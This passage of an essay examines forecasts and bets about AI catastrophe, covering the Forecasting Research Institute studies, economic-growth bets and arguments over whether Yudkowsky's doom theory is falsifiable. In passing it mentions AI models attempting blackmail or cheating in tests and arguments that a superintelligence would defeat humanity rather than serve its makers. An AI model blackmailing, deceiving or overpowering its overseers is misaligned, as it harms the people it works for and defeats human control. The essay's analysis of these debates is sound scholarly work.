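| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.)

The question in the top row did most to bring the two groups together. It was about whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models had all three abilities. To measure its effect, the researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. In the pair they treated as typical, a skeptic called Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's estimate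 rises to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If METR doesn't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps accordingly gives

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before. The Institute's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. So the best question that 22 people found in two months should close about a twentieth of the gap, and it does so mainly because the finding probably won't come. Even that may be generous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers to meet, and the harder the test, the less reassuring it is that no AI has passed it.

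The question of whether alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would halve their estimates would instead leave a typical pair about 10% further apart by the Institute's measure, even though it was the most informative question resolving by 2030 for the concerned group. Most participants expected the researchers not to halve their estimates, which would make the concerned group more worried. The skeptics wouldn't react to either answer. They learned most from whether superforecasters would change their minds, so each group would be swayed most by people like themselves. That may be a sensible way to learn, but a bet on either question would be about people's opinions rather than about AI.

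A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Even a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, narrows the gap between skeptics and concerned people by less than a percentage point, so almost all the narrowing has to come from concerned people becoming less worried. That happens slowly, as years pass without the signs they feared.

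Better questions may exist. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. If METR found all three abilities, an AI swung an election and another killed people, a skeptic might change their forecast much more than their response to any one of these events would suggest. Participants were also predicting their own future reactions, and people who dismiss an event in a ten-minute forecast might take it more seriously if it actually happened.

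But much of the disagreement concerned what happens long after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics). The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people miserable, and the skeptics gave 30%. A skeptic who expects the danger to begin centuries from now would learn little if nothing alarming happened by 2030, and neither side could collect on a bet about 2450.

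### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

Even if no single question can settle the dispute, a long series of them might show whose judgment to trust. The 2022 tournament from which the skeptics came was partly an attempt at this. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for dates from the near future to 2100. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

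By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
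| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favors the experts by a factor of 2 to 4 under the rule at the start of this section, and multiplying all four gives about 65 to 1. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who had foreseen that improvement would have done well on every row, so the table is closer to one observation than to four.

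Those factors also compare forecasts of AI progress, not theories of doom. An expert could be right about benchmark scores and wrong about whether a highly capable AI would kill anyone. The experts may have expected more from all new technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them elsewhere. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

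Individual participants' accuracy on the near-term questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. The most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by just 0.18 standard deviations, which would make a relationship hard to detect, and few of the 38 questions were about AI. Still, neither camp can cite the tournament as proof that good forecasters share its view.

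Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint about the search for bets. If extending the trend beats most experts over three years, people with very different views of the eventual outcome can all forecast that way, and their success won't show which view is right.

### What has resolved by late 2026

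Most of the questions from the 2023 study don't resolve until 2030. A few can resolve sooner, and the answer to the one on novel mathematics is already effectively yes, because AI systems have settled long-standing open problems. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result counts in favor of the skeptics' forecasting. Many people would have called it one of the most striking things an AI could do by 2030, yet it barely affects the disagreement about doom, because the study's medians imply almost no change in how worried the skeptics are and only a slight fall in the concerned group's estimate.

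A question about whether AI will do something by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a tally taken in 2026 will be biased toward people who expected fast progress. Some questions can't resolve early at all, including the ones on average US growth and on what superforecasters will think in 2030. The tournament has its own questions due by 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, at least on the speed of progress.

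### Betting on side effects

The bets people manage to agree on tend to be about AI's effect on the economy. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one of the largest, agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 that US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20% (60/300). Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't win the bet.

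Caplan has a similar bet with Barnett, described in his post *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Caplan would then pay him the value at that time of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of those shares. Caplan explained that they used shares because $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett is right. The break-even probability is again 20%, and the bet is off if either man dies first.

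Like Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, both bets avoid most of the problems with betting on extinction. But they depend on how fast people expect AI to transform the economy, not how dangerous they think it is. Caplan and Barnett both reject the case for doom, yet they are on opposite sides of their bet. Yudkowsky, who expects little economic growth before AI causes human extinction, could reasonably join Caplan's side.

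A related question in the 2023 study was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%, so there was plenty to bet on. But by the Institute's measure, learning the answer would leave a typical pair about 5% further apart on catastrophe. Participants also disagreed about whether a boom should make them more or less worried. The median concerned participant would have become more worried, but one said they would lower their estimate to about 25%, because powerful AI would have arrived and humanity would have survived the year. Unemployment is no better as a proxy for doom, since people could lose their jobs to AI that does exactly what its owners want.

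## The argument that outcomes are easier to predict than the path

Near-term bets on doom are hard to find partly because the best-known pessimists say little about what AI will do before it kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this as normal forecasting, because they think they can predict where AI development leads without predicting how it gets there. Barnett complained in 2024 that this makes their theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. An essay he wrote with colleagues a year later has "unfalsifiable" in its title.

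### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. You can't predict which numbers you will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the cube will melt. They write that in such cases "we know where almost all paths lead."

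Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it about a dozen times. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that artificial minds will exceed human ones, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it won't dutifully serve its makers, and that it will leave no survivors. They accept that an easy call can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972. Quirk still thinks the comparison with physics hints at more certainty than anyone could have about AI.

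How a superintelligence would win and when one will be developed are both hard calls. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement, says, "We do not pretend to be able to make hard calls." A breakthrough might take ten years or come tomorrow. The page compares this uncertainty to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. It also notes that the date Metaculus forecasters gave for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years.

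Yudkowsky took the same position in 2021, in an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky agreed that it would arrive eventually, but argued that the date depended on how much computing power was available, how much people knew about building minds, and how much computing power a mind would need given that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first of these. In his 2023 talk (*a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*), Yudkowsky said nobody could calculate the date, and offered a "wild guess" of zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

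Yudkowsky does answer some questions about the path, however. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he gave a probability of over 50% that any particular government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020. He also expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialized self-driving cars, a prediction that has already proved wrong if driverless taxis count. He didn't want to put a number on the chance that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity, but when Ngo pressed him, he said it was below 10%.

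In a 2022 discussion, Soares objected to people who declare that a theory has failed without first asking its supporters what they expected. "You're always welcome to ask for my predictions in advance," he wrote. Christiano then asked what Soares and Yudkowsky expected over the next five years. Soares explained that he had meant a narrower kind of question, in which someone trains an AI on a task related to alignment, describes the setup, and asks him to guess the result. He had no sharp expectations about what the field as a whole would achieve soon. His offer could still be useful, because if he and Christiano each guessed the results of fifty such experiments, both could be scored on the subject they disagree about without waiting until 2030.

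### The argument step by step

The argument for staying silent about the path has four steps:

1. Some processes end in a predictable state even though nobody can predict the route.
2. A contest with a far more capable opponent is one of these processes, because the opponent gets what it wants.
3. A superintelligence would be such an opponent, and almost anything it might want would leave no room for people.
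4. Someone can therefore be confident that superintelligence would cause extinction without knowing what AI will do next year.

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He would guess the same next chess move for Garry Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, but he expected Kasparov to win because he believed Kasparov was the better player. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn, but can be confident of getting there.

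Both predictions require knowing what the other person wants. Yudkowsky wrote that he could predict the chess result "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals," and that he had to know his friend wanted him to catch the flight. But he expects that the makers of a superintelligence won't know its goals. A passenger who knows only that the driver is skilled can predict that the driver will reach the destination, but not where it is. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to claim that nearly any goal a superintelligence might have would be fatal to humanity. Neither example supports that claim, and he argues for it separately, on the grounds that a superintelligence would have its own uses for the Earth.

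Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it certainly would. Quirk adds that nobody should build one whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. That may be enough to decide what governments should do, but someone choosing a side of a bet still needs to know which number is right.

### How well the examples fit

In 2024 Barnett replied to MIRI's announcement about its communications strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the probability of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He called the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points "a cop-out," because forecasts usually get worse further into the future. Others in the discussion answered with counterexamples.

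One example is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1/2^60, or about one in a billion billion. This proves that an outcome can be far more certain than the path to it. But physicists who know the half-life can also make predictions about the path. They give the atom a 50% chance of decaying in the first minute, and if they watch a thousand such atoms, they expect about 500 to decay in that time, usually between 470 and 530. They are sure about the hour because they have tested short-term predictions like these.

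Another example was a chemical reaction, where the final mixture is often easy to predict even though the short-lived molecules along the way are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted it because chemists have strong theory and evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that AGI leads to one particular end state, largely regardless of how people develop it. Showing that everyone is dead in that state would take still more evidence.

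Another example was the climate, since scientists can make reasonable predictions for 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single day, and that a fair comparison would be between the climate in 2100 and the climate in 2040, which is easier to predict. Someone else pointed out that a forecast for 2100 also depends on detailed assumptions about the years between, such as how much carbon people will emit.

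The best reply used the Gulf Stream as an example. One projection has it collapsing before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. A forecaster who accepts this can be more than 95% sure that the Gulf Stream will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still be there in 2040. The two forecasts are directly comparable, and the one for the later date is more certain. This is because the collapse is permanent, so the probability that it has happened cannot fall over time. The same would be true of extinction. But the forecaster still has a probability for 2040, because the projection includes a range of dates.

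Yudkowsky's favorite example is the chess engine Stockfish. In his talk, he said that he couldn't predict how you would lose to it, "but I can predict who wins the game." The rules of chess set the two sides, their opposing goals, and what counts as winning. Barnett thought the comparison left too much unexplained about AGI. He asked why creating AGI should mean playing a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only if the other loses, and why all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other. He also asked whether an AGI would want to win at all, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just ending up with more resources.

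Some features of Stockfish's play can also be predicted before the end of the game. One of the easy calls that Quirk found in the book is that someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens, presumably leaving aside deliberate sacrifices. This prediction is about the middle of the game, and it follows from the same belief about skill as the prediction about the result. The comparable claim about AI would be that increasingly capable systems won't throw away money, computing power or access they could use later, and people can check for that well before anyone dies.

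Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds could, centuries before anyone had a design that worked. Human brains likewise show that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that they are the best minds physics allows. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to inferring a probability above 80% from that.

These processes each have one likely end, but many others are certain to end and could do so in more than one way. Suppose a gambler starts with $30, bets $1 at a time on fair coin flips, and stops on reaching either $100 or nothing. The game is practically certain to end, but nobody can predict its course, and the gambler has a 30% chance of leaving with $100. If each flip instead has a 47% chance of winning, that chance drops to about 0.02%. Ruin is now easy to predict, because the small disadvantage applies to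 every flip. Someone who had recorded 2,000 earlier flips at the same table would expect about 940 wins instead of 1,000, and could usually detect the disadvantage without waiting for the gambler to go broke. Yudkowsky has no comparable record to point to, because humanity has no earlier games to observe and he thinks the odds change once AI can win.

### When a surprise removes the end

A person who predicts only the outcome also has to assume that nothing on the way will make the prediction irrelevant. Ngo raised this in 2021, using Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson as an example. Yudkowsky had argued about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the better design to improve it further. AI then advanced a long way without this, through deep learning, as companies trained large networks on thousands of chips. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his 2008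 arguments had been correct about their subject, but that other things were also true and happened first. He still expects self-improvement to matter once an AI is capable enough.

Ngo answered that anyone who draws a conclusion about the real future is also assuming that nothing else will interfere. An argument that was correct but about the wrong subject becomes incorrect once it includes that assumption. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then argued that someone told in 2008 to expect an unspecified revolution in AI should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to AI risk, and that the possibility of another revolution should have the same effect today.

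Yudkowsky thought his talk of miracles already covered this. He considered another revolution quite possible, but he compared counting on one that happened to make AI safe to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched. That is a good answer to someone who expects such a revolution, but Ngo was making a weaker claim. If revolutions can come from any direction, a forecaster should move some probability away from the single outcome their current theory predicts, even without knowing where to put it.

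### What should be visible beforehand

One critic in the 2024 discussion argued that a theory that lets someone predict an outcome should usually also let them predict some of what comes just before it. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky on the nights before. Similarly, people who expected COVID-19 to infect millions within five months also had an expectation for two months. But a pessimist about AI needn't know which company will release the best chatbot, just as the astronomer needn't know the asteroid's color.

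A commenter who shares some of the pessimists' worries replied that humanity could pass the point of no return before any recognizable sign appears. The only thing this commenter expected to see beforehand was a fairly safe AI that could do a lot of office work, and they thought its arrival probably wouldn't make anyone take the later danger more seriously. That seems right, since optimists expected useful office AI too.

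In 2021, when he was offering to bet with Yudkowsky, Christiano said his own view of AGI rested on beliefs that also applied to the next few years. If Yudkowsky answered that near-term forecasts had nothing to do with AGI, Christiano thought that would be "an important asymmetry," because each year's events could count against his own view but not against Yudkowsky's. One reader agreed that the situation was asymmetrical but still thought Yudkowsky was right. Those positions are compatible, because a person can be right about something and have no way to show it yet. But observers who can't judge the arguments themselves will reasonably give more weight to the person who keeps making testable predictions.

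Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave the best defense of staying silent in a 2023 exchange with Christiano about how much money AI would make before AGI. Byrnes expects AGI to need something beyond today's language models, and to arrive quickly once people know how to build it. He said this belief implied nothing about what language models would earn, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A physicist asked for the half-life would use other knowledge, and this would not count against the conservation law.

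Christiano had treated the belief as a prediction that AI earnings would level off somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely. Under this assumption, earnings have a 4/6 chance of passing $1 billion and a 2/6 chance of passing $100 billion. Compared with a view on which both were certain, passing $1 billion would count against Byrnes by a factor of 1.5, and passing $100 billion by a factor of 3.

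Byrnes objected that Christiano was attributing to him a view he didn't hold. He thought that translation alone, a $60 billion industry, made it obvious that AI would earn more than $1 billion without AGI, so passing that level should barely count against him. This is fair, but it only raises the threshold for the test. Christiano pointed out that if AI transformed the world before AGI arrived, that would itself be a gradual takeoff, so Byrnes had to expect earnings to level off somewhere. He asked why $1 trillion should be possible and $10 trillion impossible. After thinking about it for much of a week, Byrnes answered that he mostly expected language models to level off at the point where they assist skilled people without replacing them, though he said he could be totally wrong. His theory had seemed to imply nothing about language models, but Christiano's question led him to combine it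 with his other beliefs and form an expectation that could be checked.

### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions anyone had made using expected utility theory, the idea that an agent chooses by weighing how likely each possible result is and how much it wants that result. Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on this theory, and he expects AIs that can solve hard new problems to work roughly this way.

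Yudkowsky said there weren't many such predictions, because people had usually noticed the same things by common sense. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex. A skeptic calls this too obvious to count, although other theories of the mind don't specifically predict it. Expected utility theory also predicts familiar behavior: people want some things more than others and look for ways around rules that stand in their way. He added that only two general optimizing processes are available to study, natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen what they do.

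Ngo answered that people often fall for theories that fit known facts very well, and that testing predictions made in advance is almost the only reliable protection. Probability theory, which is just as abstract, had led to new results such as the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small random effects tends to follow a bell curve. He found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can yet verify without leading to any new results that people can check.

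Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, but suggested that this was an unrealistic wish. A person lost in a forest can guess which way is north without a proven theory of forests, but should be less confident than someone with a map. He noted that superforecasters make well-calibrated predictions about much murkier subjects, often with no explicit theory.

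This explains why he makes a forecast anyway, but it doesn't explain how confident he is. Superforecasters can do without a theory because they have scores on many settled questions to show how far to trust them. By Yudkowsky's own comparison, a guess about north deserves less confidence than a map would give, and a chance below 10% of being saved by the unexpected leaves little room for having guessed wrong. (He said that figure was low largely because humanity was unprepared to use a lucky break if it got one.)

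He did offer one prediction for the future. If developers train a large network until it solves many new problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and use those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers could look for this in current AIs. But an optimist would also expect a useful planning system to do something similar, so finding it wouldn't favor either side much.

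John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later tried to meet Ngo's challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium that can turn substance A into B and B back into A shouldn't waste energy doing both at once. More generally, Wentworth expected that at any given time biologists could assign a value to each substance in a cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. If they found an exception, he would expect them to discover a benefit to the cell that they had overlooked. One reader worried that this would make the theory impossible to disprove. Wentworth replied that if biologists looked and found no such benefit, it would be a very big strike against expected utility.

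That is an advance prediction, and a laboratory could test it. A successful test would support the idea that evolution produces efficient organisms. Yudkowsky's case depends on that idea extending to AIs, which are trained differently, and on their goals being incompatible with human survival, which no experiment on bacteria could establish.

### Confidence that can only rise

A person can't consistently expect new evidence to make them more confident on average, because they should then be more confident already. This is called conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*,

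P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* if not *E*).

Suppose a pessimist is 60% sure that current methods can't align a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the next leading model will attempt blackmail in a certain test. It does, and the pessimist becomes 75% sure. Then

0.60 = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × *x*,

which gives *x* = 0.50. If the model had behaved well, the pessimist would have had to drop to 50%. Now suppose they had thought blackmail 90% likely. They couldn't have gone up to 75% after seeing it, because even if good behavior would have brought their confidence down to zero, blackmail could raise it only to 0.60/0.90, or 67%. Someone who says that an incident is exactly what they expected can't also treat it as strong new evidence.

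A participant in the 2024 discussion applied this rule to MIRI, whose researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If some observation made them more confident, a different one would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable all along. The participant found that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this. But Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he shifted a lot because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play board games, and because of deep learning as a whole. He would have had to shift the other way if those advances hadn't come.

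This argument has limits. AlphaZero may have changed Yudkowsky's mind about how fast AI would improve without affecting his view of alignment. The rule covers only what people learn by observing, and they can also become more confident by thinking through consequences of their beliefs that they hadn't noticed. It also doesn't require anyone to say beforehand which results would change their mind. Barnett wanted people to do this because an outsider can't check whether someone would have become less confident after a result that never happened.

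### Whether one theory can be unfalsifiable

Barnett's complaint also started an argument about what "unfalsifiable" means. Martin Randall, a LessWrong user, defended the ordinary meaning, under which a single theory can be unfalsifiable. For example, the belief that Jesus will return, with no date attached, wouldn't be refuted if he didn't return tomorrow, although his return would refute everyone who said he never would.

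A user whom Randall calls Daniel replied that anyone who holds the belief must assign at least some probability to a return tomorrow, so the belief loses a little support each day that passes without one. If that probability is one in 10,000 each day, the chance of 10,000 days (about 27 years) passing without a return is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Someone who was 50% confident in the belief at the start would by then be about 27% confident.

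Daniel thinks a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory, when evidence that people expect to see would shift belief between the two. If optimists and pessimists expect the same things to happen over the next five years, neither side can complain that only the other's theory is untestable. Randall would call two such theories indistinguishable. Daniel answered that strict falsification rules out too much, since even mainstream theories of cosmology give every possible experience some tiny probability.

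Daniel's definition is more useful for betting. But the two theories can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. Barnett starts with a low probability of doom because earlier technologies didn't cause it, and if nothing in the next five years can distinguish his view from MIRI's, he has no reason to change that probability. A pessimist would say that earlier technologies are weak evidence about something smarter than people. The disagreement is then about the starting probability, which no near-term bet will settle.

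Daniel also thought the complaint was historically unfair to MIRI. MIRI had said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while most people denied both. As AI improved, many of them accepted that AGI was coming, then called the rest unfalsifiable. Randall looked at MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found predictions that AI could earn money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a body. He said they had aged very well but were all about what an AI *can* do. If the Claude of 2025 had lacked charisma, MIRI could have said that a later AI would have it.

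### The fire-alarm essay

Yudkowsky once made a demand much like Barnett's. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that there would be no agreed signal for when to start worrying about AGI, so people should begin work at once. He described a conference panel where most of the famous researchers present agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

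After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggestion was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%, and a few months later a breakthrough raised it, though not to 80%. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no model of future progress. He wrote that anyone whose model could rule something out for ten years should have weaker two-year predictions "queued up and ready to go."

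A critic who agreed with the essay's main conclusion thought this was unfair. Even someone with a perfect model wouldn't have the answer ready, because finding the *least* impressive impossible thing means searching through many candidates. Answering would also risk embarrassment for little gain. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and DeepMind might have done whatever they named. And someone who expected AGI to need a new kind of thinking wouldn't change their estimate much because of progress on narrow tasks. One of the critic's readers replied that such a view was nearly unfalsifiable if neither success nor failure could change it. Another thought Yudkowsky had overlooked that scientists can predict the climate without predicting the weather. Seven years later, someone used that comparison to defend him against Barnett.

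Taken literally, the standard doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's forecast of doom. If AGI is impossible within ten years, it is also impossible within two, so the panelists' claim had short-term consequences even if they hadn't worked them out. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone has no such consequence, because it includes no date for when someone will build one. Yudkowsky also declines to give the kind of confident timeline he criticized.

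But Yudkowsky does make confident claims about what researchers will fail to do. In the 2023 talk, he said there were predictable reasons why the current approach to AI won't produce a superintelligence that likes people or simply follows orders. The panelists made a similar kind of claim, so he could be asked his own question about alignment: what is the least impressive result that he is very confident nobody will achieve in the next two years? Soares's offer to guess the results of alignment experiments suggests that Soares, at least, could try to answer. Yudkowsky could consistently reply that no result with today's weaker AIs would count, but he would then have to give up the six incidents that he and Soares cite as evidence for alien drives. Blackmail and cheating by chatbots can support his theory only if the absence of such behavior would have weakened it.

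## The forecasting records of those who decline to predict and those who do

A person might decline to forecast the next few years of AI because their theory implies nothing about that period, or because the theory is weak and they would rather not test it. Examples about ice cubes and chess can't show which reason applies to a particular person, but that person's old statements might. Yudkowsky has been writing about the future of technology since the 1990s, and some of his claims are specific enough to check.

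### Credit without scores

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) accused Yudkowsky of taking credit for forecasts he had never made. Jotto999, who forecasts on Metaculus, compared him to a financial pundit who warns that a recession is coming at some unknowable date and says "I told you so" whenever the market falls. By Jotto999's standard, forecasters earn credit only if they register their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people can agree on whether they came true, attach numbers, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

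The evidence was mostly two tweets. In April 2022 Metaculus forecasters moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier, and in May they moved it by about as much again after DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky wrote of having to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions." He had also told Christiano that events since his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson had fit his views better than Hanson's.

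Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky was claiming only to understand AGI better than the typical Metaculus forecaster, not to have a better forecasting record. Kokotajlo made the same claim about himself, but admitted that he had little record to show and would probably do worse than Metaculus on other subjects. Jotto999 accepted the point and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post.

In his April tweet, Yudkowsky had wondered what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. He later said this implied that the forecast would move again, and called the tweet "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one." Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, pointed out that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the tweet. Another reader, artifex, thought the prediction was too easy, because the forecasts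 moved so much that artifex gave an 80% chance of a five-year shortening at some point in the next three years. On Metaculus's question about general AI, the forecast date was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September, and 2038 some months later.

The forecasters' change of mind may also have had less to do with AI's capabilities than it seemed. One of them, David Johnston, moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. He explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language and games in one system, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt without showing that AI was much more capable than he had thought.

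Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought Jotto999's standard excluded too much evidence. People judge most theories by how well they fit what is already known, so an informal success should count for something, though he called the evidence in this case very small. He also complained of a double standard, because Jotto999 had objected to calling Yudkowsky's informal successes a track record but soon afterwards approvingly shared a list of his informal failures. The complaint is fair, and both should get the same small weight, because anyone can pick examples that suit their view. For example, Yudkowsky bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year, but a registry of bets that another reader found listed two he had lost and none he had won.

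Yudkowsky had said he avoided numbers because he feared that probabilities put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions" and thought that talk of AGI dates was bad for people's mental health, although he conceded that his behavior suggested a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them. Someone who can forecast three years ahead might still fail at thirty, but Jotto999 would expect even less from someone who couldn't manage three. This is plausible, although in the tournament described earlier, near-term accuracy had almost no connection to estimates of long-term risk.

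### The 2008 debate as events have scored it

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains the full debate that Yudkowsky says he came out of better. The debate was about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but the two men also made many other claims, and these have fared differently.

Yudkowsky's clearest success concerns how AIs would acquire knowledge. Hanson expected AIs to be able to use CYC, a large database of hand-entered common-sense facts, well before they could use "random human writings." This claim takes hardly any judgment to score, and Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, said language models had clearly falsified it. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models are much closer to that approach than to CYC, though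 developers also train them on human feedback and on problems with known answers.

Hanson did worse on timing too. He had asked specialists how far their fields had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years, and used the answers to argue that human-level AI was centuries away. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, estimated that her field had come 5% of the way, a rate at which it would need another 380 years. In 2022 Christiano gave a language model ten random puzzles of the kind she worked on, and it got nine right. Hanson also thought computer emulations of human brains would probably come before AI written from scratch, but such emulations are still not close.

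Hanson gave more weight than Yudkowsky to computing power and to what he called content, meaning accumulated knowledge rather than clever design. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that progress since their debate fits Hanson's side better because it has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Language models are thus evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a general method would work and for Hanson's view of what it would need. An observer has to decide which of these points mattered more to the debate.

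Yudkowsky did badly at predicting the size of the project. He thought the typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep insights and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Christiano wrote in 2022 that nine people taking over the world this way looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and about 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and said he had already become less confident in small teams. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A small team could still have a decisive insight, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed, but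 the evidence clearly points against it.

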